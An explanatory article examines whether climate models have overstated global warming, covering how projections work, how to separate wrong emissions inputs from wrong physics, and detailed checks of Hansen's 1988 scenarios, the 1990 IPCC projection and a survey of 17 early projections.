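# Have climate models overstated warming? How to check past projections against observations

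## What a climate projection is and how it can miss

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how the planet's temperature, winds, rain, ice and ocean currents respond when the Earth starts to gain or lose energy. Scientists have used these models to project global temperature since about 1970. Anyone can now compare many of the old projections with the thermometer record, but people who have done so disagree about the result.

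Some critics hold that climate models have overstated warming for decades. The most official statement of this view comes from five researchers whom the US Energy Secretary recruited in 2025. In *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) wrote that global models generally show too much recent warming at the surface and too much extra warming in the air above it. Spencer, one of the five, made a stronger claim about the tropics in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*. He compared 39 models with weather balloons, satellites and other records, and found that every model showed the tropical atmosphere warming faster than any of the three kinds of observation did.

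Others think the planet is warming faster than projected. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, argued with "greater than 99 percent confidence" that carbon dioxide warms the planet substantially more than the best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Some journalists go much further. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, wrote that warming is running "faster than any of the models predicted".

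Models can appear to overstate or understate warming, depending on the start year and the generation of models used. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reported both results in December 2025, in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Since 1970, the average of the newest generation of models has warmed about 23% faster than the real world. But the real world has warmed at about 0.4°C per decade over the past 15 years, and its trend over the past 18 is above the range that covers 90% of the previous generation's models. In the IPCC's sixth assessment in 2021, Chen, Rojas and colleagues concluded in *Framing, Context and Methods* that past projections are "broadly consistent with subsequent observations", based on limited evidence with high agreement.

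### What a model computes

The simplest climate models fit in a spreadsheet. An energy balance model treats the Earth as a single point that absorbs sunlight and radiates heat, and it calculates one thing, the surface temperature. A common form is

C × dT/dt = F − λT

Here T is the warming since the start and C is the heat capacity of the climate system, nearly all of which is in the ocean. F is the forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy budget caused by greenhouse gases, aerosols, the sun or volcanoes, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Aerosols are small airborne particles, many of them from burning fuel, and overall they cool the planet. λ is the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming.

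Two standard measures follow from this equation. If forcing rises and then holds steady, the planet warms until the extra heat escaping matches the forcing, and T settles at F/λ. Doubling carbon dioxide adds roughly 3.7 W/m² of forcing, and the eventual warming, 3.7/λ, is called the equilibrium climate sensitivity. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, which makes λ about 1.2.

The ocean takes centuries to reach equilibrium, so the transient climate response (TCR) is more useful than the equilibrium figure for a thirty-year check. TCR is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles when it rises by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. It is smaller than the equilibrium figure because the ocean is still absorbing heat. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* gives the IPCC's likely range as 1.4 to 2.2°C. When forcing grows slowly, warming increases nearly in proportion to it, and the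 middle of that range works out at about half a degree for each W/m².

An energy balance model cannot calculate the climate's sensitivity, because the modeller has to supply it. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that the projections of the early 1970s mostly worked this way. The modeller took a path for future carbon dioxide, borrowed a sensitivity from a more detailed model, and calculated the warming.

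The more detailed models are now the main tool. A general circulation model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, typically about 100 km across in the middle latitudes and stacked in dozens of layers. It solves the equations for moving fluids, heat and moisture in each box, then repeats the calculation for the next time step. Simulating a century in half-hour steps takes about 1.75 million steps, according to UCAR's *climate modeling*. Halving the width of the boxes requires about ten times as much computing. The model calculates storms, sea ice and climate sensitivity rather than taking them as inputs. The most elaborate versions, Earth system models, add vegetation and the carbon cycle.

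Clouds are hard to model because they form on scales far smaller than a grid box. Modellers represent them with approximate formulas called parameterisations, which McSweeney and Hausfather (2018), in *How do climate models work?*, describe as a way to fill the gaps that the grid leaves. The formulas contain numbers that observations constrain only loosely, so modellers must choose their values.

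General circulation models also produce weather and El Niños of their own. El Niño and its opposite, La Niña, are swings in the tropical Pacific that warm or cool the whole globe for a year or so. They are the best-known part of internal variability, which is climate change that happens without any forcing. A model's El Niños arrive in different years from the real ones. Averaging many runs cancels them out, so the average is smoother than any real temperature record would be.

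### What the thermometers measure

Several groups estimate global mean surface temperature. NASA, NOAA (the US weather and ocean agency), Berkeley Earth, and Britain's Hadley Centre with the University of East Anglia each combine air temperatures from stations on land with water temperatures from ships and buoys. The EU's Copernicus programme instead publishes a reanalysis, which uses historical observations to keep a weather-forecasting model close to what actually happened. The groups report changes from a reference period because a change is easier to establish than the planet's absolute temperature.

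Model temperatures are usually air temperatures over both land and sea, and in models the air over the sea warms slightly faster than the water. According to Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, a model's trend for 1970–2017 is about 7% lower, give or take 5%, when calculated from the same mix as the observations, with air temperatures over land and water temperatures at sea. Comparing a model's air temperatures directly with the observations therefore exaggerates its warming relative to them by several per cent.

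### Projections, forecasts and hindcasts

Modellers can't calculate future emissions from physics, so they assume a path for emissions or concentrations, called a scenario. The result is a projection of what the temperature will do if the inputs follow that path. A forecast says what will happen without that condition. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen (2026) expected a record and disputed Hausfather's June estimate of a 26.6% chance. Both men were forecasting, and the year's temperature will be evidence for one or the other whatever emissions do. If a projection's scenario did not come true, a mismatch with the observed temperature is not a failure in the same sense, and the projection needs a different kind of check.

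In a hindcast, the modeller runs the model over past years, using the best estimates of what greenhouse gases, aerosols, the sun and volcanoes did. This removes the guesswork about inputs, but the modeller can already know how much warming occurred. Lewis (2023), a critic of high estimates of climate sensitivity, called the good match between one generation of models and the warming since 1970 "perhaps unsurprising", since the modellers knew most of that warming while developing and tuning the models.

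Modellers adjust the loosely known numbers most often to balance the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere; 70% of respondents did so in a 2014 survey that Carbon Brief cites. Modellers do not feed past temperatures into the program, and Gavin Schmidt of NASA told Carbon Brief that they monitor the global trend "for sanity" but do not generally tune to it precisely. Even light monitoring matters, though, because a team would look for a bug if its model cooled through the 1990s but not if the model happened to match observations.

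In the newest generation of models, however, warming since 1970 is about 23% too fast, even though most of those years are hindcast. Modelers can evidently miss the observed warming even when they already know it. A good hindcast is therefore some evidence for a model, though weaker than a good projection of the same length. How much weaker depends on tuning choices that outsiders can rarely reconstruct.

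So it matters when the hindcast ends for each generation of models. Since 1995 the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has had modelling centres run the same experiments, so that differences in the results come from the models, not the set-up. The IPCC has drawn on each round in turn. The table combines dates from RealClimate, Skeptical Science and, for the latest round, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026).

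| Generation | Run in about | Historical inputs end | Scenarios after that | IPCC report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual models and simple energy balance models | 1970 to 2001 | Varies | Each author's or report's own | First (1990), Second (1995), Third (2001) |
| CMIP3 | 2004 | 2000 | SRES | Fourth (2007) |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | 2005 | RCPs | Fifth (2013) |
| CMIP6 | 2020 | 2014 | SSPs | Sixth (2021) |
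| CMIP7 | 2026 onward | 2021 | Seven new paths, from "high" to "very low" | Seventh (no agreed date as of May 2026) |

SRES, RCP and SSP are successive families of scenarios. The second and third columns differ. CMIP5 modellers, for example, used assumed inputs from 2006 but ran their models in about 2011, so they already knew the temperatures up to then. Of the 56 years from 1970 to 2025, perhaps 15 were still in the future when modellers ran CMIP5, and about five when they ran CMIP6. The crude models of the 1970s and 1980s are obsolete for practical purposes, but they have by far the longest record of projections made before the temperatures were known.

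### Three ways to miss

A projection can go wrong because its inputs were wrong, because the model responded wrongly to them, or because internal variability pushed the real climate above or below the path set by greenhouse gases and other forcings. Usually all three happen together.

| | Projection | Real world |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in forcing (W/m²) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Warming per W/m² (°C) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
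| Forced warming (°C) | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Internal variability (°C) | 0 | −0.05 |
| Total warming (°C) | 1.20 | 0.75 |

The projection overshoots by 0.45°C. A newspaper could fairly report that it was 60% too high. But the modeller expected 0.4 W/m² more forcing than arrived, and at the model's own response this accounts for 0.24°C. The excessive response, 0.1°C too much for each of the 1.6 W/m² that did arrive, adds 0.16°C. A La Niña at the end of the period supplies the remaining 0.05°C. The model's physics was 20% too sensitive, not 60%. (The split between the first two errors depends slightly on the order of the subtraction. Charging the extra forcing at the real world's response gives 0.20°C each.)

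If the same modeller had assumed a rise in forcing of only 1.25 W/m², the projection would have matched the observed warming of 0.75°C exactly, even though the model was still 20% too sensitive. A projection can get the temperature right because two errors cancel. So James Hansen's 1988 projection, the one both camps cite most, proves little until someone separates the forcing it assumed from the model's response to that forcing.

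Internal variability matters less as the period lengthens, because the forced warming keeps growing while the natural swings do not. Chen and colleagues note that natural variability can hide or intensify human-caused change for a decade or more. Hausfather treats 15 years as the shortest period worth calculating a trend for, and even then he suspects that the end points steepened the trend somewhat, because 2011 had a strong La Niña and 2024 an El Niño. The longer record has made testing practical. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, describe the forced signals as now "emerging from the noise" in the observations.

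### When an overstatement is systematic

Models have systematically overstated warming only if independent projections have consistently come out too warm, by more than chance and measurement error can explain. The same test applies to claims of systematic understatement, with errors in the opposite direction.

How large a miss must be to count depends on measurement error and chance. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Projections that each pass this test can still show a pattern if their small misses are in the same direction. If six independent projections were each equally likely to err high or low, all six would err on the same side about once in 32 tries.

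Independence is by far the hardest condition to meet. Spencer's 39 out of 39 is good evidence of a mismatch in that layer of the tropical air over those years, but it doesn't amount to 39 separate tests, because modelling groups learn from each other's published methods and all 39 models are compared with the same single run of real weather. If internal variability kept the tropics cool over the period, every model would look too warm. The recent run of fast warming has the same weakness as evidence for the other side, since it is one episode, however many models fall below it. Projections made in different decades by different people, over periods that overlap less, are closer to independent trials.

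Christy and colleagues blame exaggerated projections on "overly sensitive models" and "implausible extreme scenarios", which are separate claims. A hindcast uses estimates of what actually happened, so a future scenario can't explain why it shows too much warming. Conversely, even a model with perfect physics will project extreme warming if it is given extreme emissions. The IPCC's sixth assessment did not judge how likely its scenarios were, and Dingley and colleagues stress that scenarios are not forecasts.

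The raw average of the models is also not the same as the IPCC's projection. Veronika Eyring, a climate modeller at the German Aerospace Center, told Carbon Brief that the sixth assessment took the models' mismatches with past warming into account when it assessed future warming. Evidence that the CMIP6 average warms too much is therefore not enough to show that the IPCC overstated warming.

Public statements are a third thing to check. *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, the glossary of the IPCC's sixth assessment, describes "business as usual" as a scenario with no new policies and with social and economic trends continuing. A speaker who applies the phrase to an extreme scenario is presenting an assumption as a forecast, even if the modellers made no mistake. Aris's claim that warming is faster than any model predicted is wrong, because by Hausfather's figures recent warming is only slightly above the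 CMIP6 average. The claims in the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* are also public statements, and whether they were right is a separate question from whether the science and models of the day were.

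## Separating wrong inputs from wrong physics

The usual way to check a projection is to plot modelled and observed temperatures against time. This tests both the assumed greenhouse gases and the model's response to them. Plotting temperature against forcing instead tests the response alone. A modeller who assumed too much methane gets a line that extends too far to the right, but its slope, the warming per W/m², is still correct if the physics is.

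Hausfather and colleagues made both comparisons for each projection in their survey. They calculated the implied TCR by scaling the slope to a doubling of carbon dioxide.

### From a slope to an implied TCR

The formula follows from the energy balance equation, C × dT/dt = F − λT, whose left-hand side is the heat going into the ocean. While forcing rises slowly and steadily, the deep ocean stays cold, and the surface loses heat to it roughly in proportion to its own warming. Write that loss as κT, where κ measures how readily the ocean takes up heat. Then κT = F − λT, and so

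T = F / (λ + κ)

Warming is now proportional to forcing. The TCR is the warming when forcing reaches F2x, the amount that comes from doubled carbon dioxide, so TCR = F2x / (λ + κ). Combining the two equations removes λ + κ:

implied TCR = F2x × ΔT/ΔF

ΔT and ΔF are the changes over the period of the comparison, and F2x is 3.7 W/m², the value Hausfather and colleagues used throughout. In the earlier invented example, the projection's 1.2°C of warming from 2.0 W/m² of forcing gives an implied TCR of 2.2°C, and the real world's 0.75°C from 1.6 W/m² gives 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues fitted a line through all the years instead of using the end points. For the real world, they paired five temperature records with 1,000 versions of the forcing history, which gave 5,000 combinations.

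The proportional rule fails when forcing changes abruptly. A volcanic eruption can cut forcing within months, far faster than the ocean can respond, so Hausfather and colleagues counted only human-caused forcing. The implied TCR is also too low when forcing grows very fast, because the surface lags behind. If forcing stops growing, the surface keeps warming for a while as the ocean catches up, so ΔT increases while ΔF does not, and the implied TCR is too high. Hausfather and colleagues thought the rule probably held for projections whose forcing grew at a rate within a factor of about 1.3 of the real one. Only one of the three scenarios in Hansen's 1988 projection meets that condition.

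### Hansen's three scenarios

*Global Climate Changes as Forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies Three-Dimensional Model* (Hansen, Fung and colleagues, 1988) used a NASA climate model that was crude by today's standards. It divided the globe into boxes of 8° latitude by 10° longitude, roughly 900 by 1,100 km at the equator, and held the ocean's horizontal heat transport fixed. Its equilibrium sensitivity was 4.2°C, well above the IPCC's present best estimate of 3°C. The team ran the model once for each scenario, using observed greenhouse gas levels up to 1984 and assumed levels afterwards.

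Forcing grew exponentially in Scenario A and roughly in a straight line in Scenario B. In Scenario C it stopped growing in 2000. The carbon dioxide figures below come from *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018) by McKitrick and Christy, who are critics of the projection. The forcing comparisons for A and B come from Hausfather and colleagues and cover 1988 to 2017. The comparison for C comes from RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018) and covers 1984 to 2012. RealClimate updated the trends in January 2026.

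| | Carbon dioxide in 2017 (ppm) | Growth in forcing, compared with the best estimate | Warming since 1984 (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 410 | 97% faster | 0.35 |
| Scenario B | 403 | 27% faster | 0.29 |
| Scenario C | 368 | About 40% slower | 0.15 |
| Real world | 407 | | 0.23 |

The excess came from greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. The real carbon dioxide concentration in 2017 was between those of Scenarios A and B. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, four years before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. For Scenario A they also doubled the contribution of the two main CFCs to stand in for minor gases. Steve McIntyre, another critic, calculated in Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988* (2008) that the CFCs in Scenario A end up with nearly twice the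 forcing of carbon dioxide. A reader of the 1988 paper could easily miss this.

In the paper, Hansen called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three" and wrote that Scenario A must "eventually be on the high side of reality" because resources are finite. In 1987 testimony that Climate Audit quotes, he also picked B as the most plausible, though he guessed that the world was heading somewhere between A and B.

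Hansen described the scenarios more loosely in his spoken statement to the Senate on 23 June 1988 (*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*). He called A "business as usual", C "draconian emission cuts" and B only "intermediate", although he used B for his maps of future July temperatures. A senator could reasonably have taken A for the forecast. One of the paper's graphs encouraged that reading by continuing only Scenario A to 2050, as Climate Audit's *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* points out. Hansen therefore caused some of the later confusion about what he had predicted, regardless of how good the model was.

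Hansen testified that the probability that the previous 30 years' warming was a chance fluctuation was about 1%. The testimony's famous 99% confidence refers to this estimate, not to the scenarios.

### How much of the overshoot was physics

Between 1988 and 2017 Scenario B warmed about 54% more than the real world, while its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate. If warming is proportional to forcing, the errors multiply:

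1.54 = 1.27 × 1.21

The excess forcing therefore accounts for a little over half of the overshoot. The rest implies that the model produced about 21% too much warming for each W/m². Hausfather and colleagues wrote that mismatched forcings "largely" explain the difference, which slightly overstates their role in Scenario B.

They nevertheless found Scenario B's implied TCR consistent with observations, because the 21% gap is within the uncertainty from weather variability over thirty years and an uncertain forcing history. If Hansen's model shared the 7% bias from comparing air temperatures with water temperatures at sea, the gap would shrink to about 13%.

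Scenario A gives another indication of how far to trust the 21%. It came from the same model as Scenario B, so a perfect method would find the same implied TCR for both. In Hausfather and colleagues' skill scores, 1 is a perfect match and each 0.01 below that is an error of roughly 1% of the observed value. Scenario A scored 0.38 on temperature, an overshoot of about 62%. Dividing its warming ratio of 1.62 by its forcing ratio of 1.97 gives 0.82. So physics that looked 21% too sensitive in Scenario B looks about 18% too insensitive in Scenario A, as one would expect if forcing grew too fast for surface temperature to keep up.

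Scenario C, with its flat forcing, did worse: its implied TCR was too high to be consistent with observations, and its skill score was only 0.28. Hausfather and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the method rather than a fault in the model, and they are surely right. By the same reasoning, Scenario A's good score of 0.81 on implied TCR is only weak evidence in the model's favor. Scenario B is the best scenario for judging the model, which had a sensitivity of 4.2°C and probably did overstate warming somewhat.

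How much of the overshoot comes from the model's physics depends on the forcing estimate, which has changed considerably. In *Hansen's 1988 projections*, Gavin Schmidt (2007) put Scenario B's excess forcing at only 5 to 10%. Schmidt disclosed that Hansen was his boss at the time. Skeptical Science used 5% in 2010, which left most of the overshoot to the physics, and judged the model's sensitivity about 25% too high. By 2018 RealClimate had raised its estimate of the excess to 20 to 30%. The last column of the table divides the warming ratio by the forcing ratio in each case.

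| Assessment | Warming compared over | Excess forcing in B | Excess warming in B | Left for the physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavin Schmidt, 2007 | 1984–2006 | 5 to 10% | 0 to 14% | −9 to +9% |
| Skeptical Science, 2010 | 1984 to about 2010 | 5% | 30% | +24% |
| RealClimate, 2018 | 1984–2017 | 20 to 30% | 33 to 47% | +3 to +23% |
| Hausfather and colleagues, 2020 | 1988–2017 | 27% | 54% | +21% |

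Some of the increase in the excess forcing is probably real, because Schmidt's forcing data stopped in 2003 and RealClimate's in 2012, which gave the gap between assumed and actual CFCs more time to widen. RealClimate also made a small error in the model's favour. It cut Scenario B's trend by 20 to 30% and got 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, "remarkably close" to the observed 0.19 to 0.21. To remove an excess of 20 to 30%, it should have divided the trend by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23.

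In the trends updated in January 2026, Scenario B warms by 0.29°C per decade, 26% more than the observed 0.23°C. RealClimate's 2018 trends, which also start in 1984 and use the same NASA record, show an overshoot of 47%. They are a fairer comparison than the 54% figure, which covers 1988 to 2017. The gap has therefore narrowed substantially as warm years have accumulated since 2017. However, dividing the new 26% by the old 27% forcing figure wouldn't show that the model's physics is right, because the forcing figure covers different years.

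### The 1990 IPCC projection

The first IPCC report, published in 1990, had a similar problem. Its main projection came from a simple energy balance model with equilibrium sensitivities of 1.5, 2.5 (the best estimate) and 4.5°C. In its "business as usual" scenario, the world would warm 0.7 to 1.5°C by 2030.

David Frame and Dáithí Stone checked this in *Assessment of the first consensus prediction on climate change* (2012). By 2010, half-way through the forty years, a straight line would give 0.35 to 0.75°C. Maclean's' *IPCC plus 20* reports that the observed warming was about 0.35 to 0.39°C, at the bottom of that range, and complained that the Canadian broadcaster CBC had covered the study as a triumph. (The straight line is a little harsh, because the projected warming was supposed to speed up.)

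Frame and Stone then tested the physics separately. As dana1981 (2012) describes in *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming Projections*, they ran a simple model much like the one from 1990 with the greenhouse gases that had actually accumulated, then ran it again with the sun and aerosols included. Greenhouse gases had grown about 20% more slowly than the IPCC assumed, partly because of the Montreal Protocol and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The model did well with the real inputs. Frame and Stone concluded that scientists in 1990 already understood the climate well enough to make credible statements about the next couple of decades, although they acknowledged that the projection had succeeded partly for the wrong reasons.

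Rerunning a model with the right inputs is better than correcting its results afterwards, because the rerun properly accounts for the ocean's delayed response. McIntyre suggested in 2008 that NASA do this with Hansen's model. Even with the right inputs, 21 years is a short test period. Frame and Stone estimated natural variability from 587 segments of model simulations with constant forcing, and 90% of them had temperature changes within about 0.19°C of zero. The observed warming was roughly twice that, so natural variability alone is unlikely to explain it. But a model that was 30% too sensitive would have missed by only about 0.12°C, which natural variability could easily mask.

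Hausfather and colleagues used data up to 2017. Over that period, the projection's forcing grew 55% faster than their best estimate. This gap is much larger than the 20% shortfall in greenhouse gases, but their estimate also includes aerosols and other human influences, and it covers more years. The projection's skill score was 0.63 on temperature and 0.86 on implied TCR. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the temperature score means projected warming was about 37% too high. Dividing 1.37 by 1.55 gives 0.88, so the 1990 physics seems to produce about 12% too little warming for a given forcing.

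Some of that 12% may be an artefact, because forcing that grows too fast lowers the implied TCR. Even so, there is no sign that the projection was too sensitive, and its headline warming was too high because its inputs were too high.

### Headline or physics

Critics usually compare the headline warming projection with observed temperatures. Michaels and Maue (2018), in *Thirty Years On, How Well Do Global Warming Predictions Stand Up?*, did this for Hansen's scenarios over thirty years and concluded that Scenario C fit best. This comparison shows whether the warming that Hansen publicised occurred. Scenarios A and B both projected too much. A government that had planned around Scenario A in 1988 would have prepared for about 60% too much warming by 2017, and knowing that the error came from the scenario's CFC assumptions would have helped it little.

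Defenders such as Schmidt ask whether the model responded correctly to the gases that actually accumulated. This question matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a climate model today, because the model will be run with new scenarios.

Both sides sometimes treat the accuracy of a forecast as if it settled whether the physics was right, or the reverse. McKitrick and Christy complained with some reason about an Associated Press article that said Hansen's forecasts "pretty much" came true. A 54% overshoot is hard to describe that way, even if the physics was roughly right. Michaels and Maue argued that the temperature is "acting as if those [emissions] cuts have already been made". Their comparison doesn't support that claim about physics, because the real forcing grew more slowly than in Scenario B and faster than in Scenario C, and the real warming was also between the two.

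It also matters which scenarios critics show. According to RealClimate, Michaels told Congress in 1998 that Hansen's predictions were wrong by 300%, using a graph from which he had erased Scenarios B and C. McIntyre was fairer, agreeing that nobody should assess Hansen on Scenario A, and he thought B was a more reasonable test of the model.

McKitrick and Christy compared trends, which gave them a better case for Scenario C than Michaels and Maue had. From 1982 to 2017 Scenario C warmed by 0.18°C per decade, and NASA's record shows 0.19°C. They also noted that Scenarios B and C include an imaginary eruption in 2015, which cooled them just before the comparison ended, while a strong El Niño warmed the real world. They suggested that greenhouse gases might have had very little effect on the climate after the 1990s. If so, the real world should have kept following Scenario C. But the observed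 warming since 1984 is now 0.23°C per decade, compared with 0.15°C in Scenario C, so the real world is closer to Scenario B.

### Could the correction hide a bad model?

McKitrick and Christy also object to correcting the forcing at all. They argue that converting greenhouse gases into forcing is an essential part of the modelling, so nobody should adjust the result afterwards. This objection mostly fails for Scenario B because, as they acknowledge, the assumed amounts of methane and CFCs were themselves too high.

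The implied TCR can treat a mistake in the physics as a wrong input. This happens when a model calculates too much forcing from the right amount of gas. For example, the 1990 IPCC report calculated carbon dioxide's forcing as 6.3 × ln(C/C₀), where C/C₀ is the ratio of the new concentration to the old. Later research reduced the 6.3 to 5.35, as a reader noted in the comments on dana1981's article. The report's formula therefore gave 4.4 W/m² for a doubling of carbon dioxide instead of 3.7, which is 18% too much. Some of the 55% excess in the report's forcing may come from this kind of error rather than from wrong assumptions about emissions.

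Aerosols are a more serious difficulty because scientists rely partly on models to estimate how much they cool the planet, whereas greenhouse gases can be measured in a sample of air. If the real forcing grew 20% more than the best estimate, Scenario B's excess forcing would be only 6%, and the model would be about 45% too sensitive. If the real forcing grew 20% less, the excess would be 59% and the model's sensitivity would be about right. Someone could therefore make a bad model look accurate by choosing a low estimate of the real forcing. Michaels and Maue suspect such an error in the mainstream models, and say that newer work with better aerosol measurements projects about half as much warming.

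Hausfather and colleagues used 1,000 versions of the forcing history to carry its uncertainty through the calculation. That is honest, but it makes the test easier to pass. Scenario B's skill score on implied TCR has an uncertainty range of 0.41 to 0.98, so the error could be anything from about 2% to 59%. With a range that wide, being consistent with observations is only weak evidence that a projection was accurate.

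A stronger reply is that most of Scenario B's correction doesn't depend on aerosols. RealClimate found that the overestimate of CFCs was almost as large as the whole excess in forcing. A personal blog post, *How Well Has Hansen's 1988 Climate Model Performed?* (2026), reaches a similar result with data up to 2025 and no aerosols. It puts the real forcing from CFCs at 40% of what Scenario B assumed, from methane at 78%, and from carbon dioxide at 105%. The gases' combined forcing was 88% of Scenario B's. That figure understates the error, because the post counts forcing from 1750, which includes two centuries when the scenario and the real world were the same.

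The correction can also count against a model. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed warming closely, with a skill score of 0.91. But it failed on implied TCR because it left out every human influence except carbon dioxide and made up for the missing forcing with too much warming per W/m².

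## How the early projections scored

Mitchell's projection is one of 17 that Hausfather and colleagues compared with observations, both over time and relative to forcing. Earlier checks had each covered one model or a couple of IPCC reports. Hausfather told Scientific American that nobody had collected all the old predictions before, partly because the models had changed so much.

### Which projections they counted

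The team searched the literature up to the early 1990s for papers that gave a global temperature for at least two future dates, along with the carbon dioxide concentrations behind it. They found eleven, with 14 projections between them, after excluding papers that calculated only the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. For later years they added the main projections from the IPCC reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001, for a total of 17. They also scored the 2007 report but left it out of the main count because ten years of data was too little to be useful.

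Each comparison ran from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. Five of the 1970s projections stopped in 2000. The team set 2017 as the last year because their 1,000 versions of the forcing history ended that year. The five temperature records came from NASA, NOAA, Berkeley Earth, the Hadley Centre, and the researchers Cowtan and Way. Where the team could not recompute an old model's forcing from published formulas, they read it off the graphs.

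### Results

When compared by temperature change over time, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four projected too much warming: economist William Nordhaus's from 1977, Schneider and Thompson's from 1981, and Hansen's Scenarios A and B from 1988. Three projected too little: Rasool and Schneider's from 1971, one of Hansen's two scenarios from 1981, and his Scenario C from 1988.

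Eight of the 17 projections assumed forcing outside the range of real-world estimates, so temperature alone was a poor test of their physics. Fourteen were consistent with observations when judged by implied TCR, which relates warming to forcing. Mitchell's projection and Scenario C had too much warming for their forcing, and Rasool and Schneider's had too little.

The skill scores show how large the misses were. The score compares a projection's error with the error of someone who predicted no change at all:

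skill = 1 − (error of the projection) / (error of predicting no change)

A projection scores 0 if it does no better than predicting no change, and below 0 if it does worse. Because predicting no change misses all of the observed warming, a score of 0.7 means an error of about 30% of that warming. An error of a given size gets the same score whether the projection was too high or too low.

| Projection | Years checked | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied TCR | Warming over time |
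|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Consistent |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Too little |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Consistent |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 | Consistent |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Too much |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | 0.82 | Too much |
| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 | Consistent |
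| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77 | 0.87 | Too little |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Consistent |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 | Consistent |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Consistent |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 | Consistent |
| Average of all 18, with the 2007 report | | 0.69 | 0.69 | |

The average error was therefore about 31%. NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right* described most of the models as "quite accurate", which is a little generous. But in the same article Schmidt, a co-author of the survey, pointed out that in the 1970s the Earth had been cooling for a few decades. Nobody could have tuned a model to warming that had not yet shown up. For the oldest projections, getting the direction right and the size within about a third was a success.

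Correcting for forcing raised the number of consistent projections from 10 to 14 but left the average skill unchanged. The five projections that became consistent all scored higher after the correction, and Scenario A's score rose the most. Most of the 1970s projections scored lower.

### Right answers for partly wrong reasons

The 1970s scores fell because those models had two errors whose effects on temperature offset each other. Most of the models assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing immediately, which amounts to leaving κ, the term for ocean heat uptake, out of the equation T = F / (λ + κ). Each W/m² of forcing therefore produced too much warming. But the models included only forcing from carbon dioxide, so their total forcing was too low.

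*Happy 35th birthday, global warming!* (Rahmstorf, 2010) goes through the arithmetic in the geochemist Wallace Broecker's 1975 paper. Broecker assumed that emissions would grow by 3% a year and that half of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air. He projected a concentration of 403 ppm in 2010, and the actual figure was 390 ppm. He also assumed 0.3°C of warming for each 10% increase in carbon dioxide, or about 2.2°C for a doubling, and projected 0.8°C of warming for the twentieth century. The observed warming was about 0.7°C.

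Rahmstorf estimated that including the ocean's delay would have cut Broecker's projected warming by about a third, to roughly 0.53°C. But Broecker also used a climate sensitivity of 2.2°C, below today's best estimate of 3°C. Using 3°C raises the figure to 0.73°C. The two errors mostly offset each other, so his projection was within about 0.1°C of the observed warming.

Rahmstorf thought Broecker was also lucky with the gases he left out, because their warming and the cooling from aerosols largely cancel. The two roughly cancel over the whole period since pre-industrial times, but much less so over the years these projections covered. McKitrick's (2020) critique of the survey included a comment from Nic Lewis that total forcing has grown more than 50% faster since 1970 than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. Lewis concluded that any early model that matched both observed temperature and observed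 carbon dioxide must have been more than 50% too sensitive.

Mitchell's was the only 1970s projection in which carbon dioxide grew in line with observations, and its implied TCR was about 59% too high, roughly as Lewis argues. In most of the others, carbon dioxide was too high, which partly made up for the gases they left out. Their errors in implied TCR were smaller, about 28% for Broecker's and 49% for Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection. Lewis is right about the direction of the error, but his figure is too high for most of these projections.

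These overestimates of carbon dioxide came up again in 2025, when Christy and colleagues, in their review for the US Energy Department, used a graph from the survey's supplement to argue that real concentrations had followed the low end of the IPCC's scenarios. Hausfather objected in The Climate Brink's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research* that the graph doesn't show the scenarios they named, and that total forcing in the older models was if anything too low. He is right about forcing in the 1970s projections, but it grew too fast in Hansen's Scenarios A and B and in the 1990 IPCC report.

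Broecker judged his paper more harshly than Rahmstorf did, writing in 2017 that his prediction, "although correct, was the product of dumb luck". He had also tried to predict natural variability, using an ice core from Camp Century in northern Greenland that appeared to show cycles of 80 and 180 years. He extended these cycles forward and expected natural cooling to give way to natural warming, which would add to the effect of carbon dioxide. The planet did begin to warm in 1976–1977, within two years of publication, but cores from elsewhere in Greenland did not contain the cycles.

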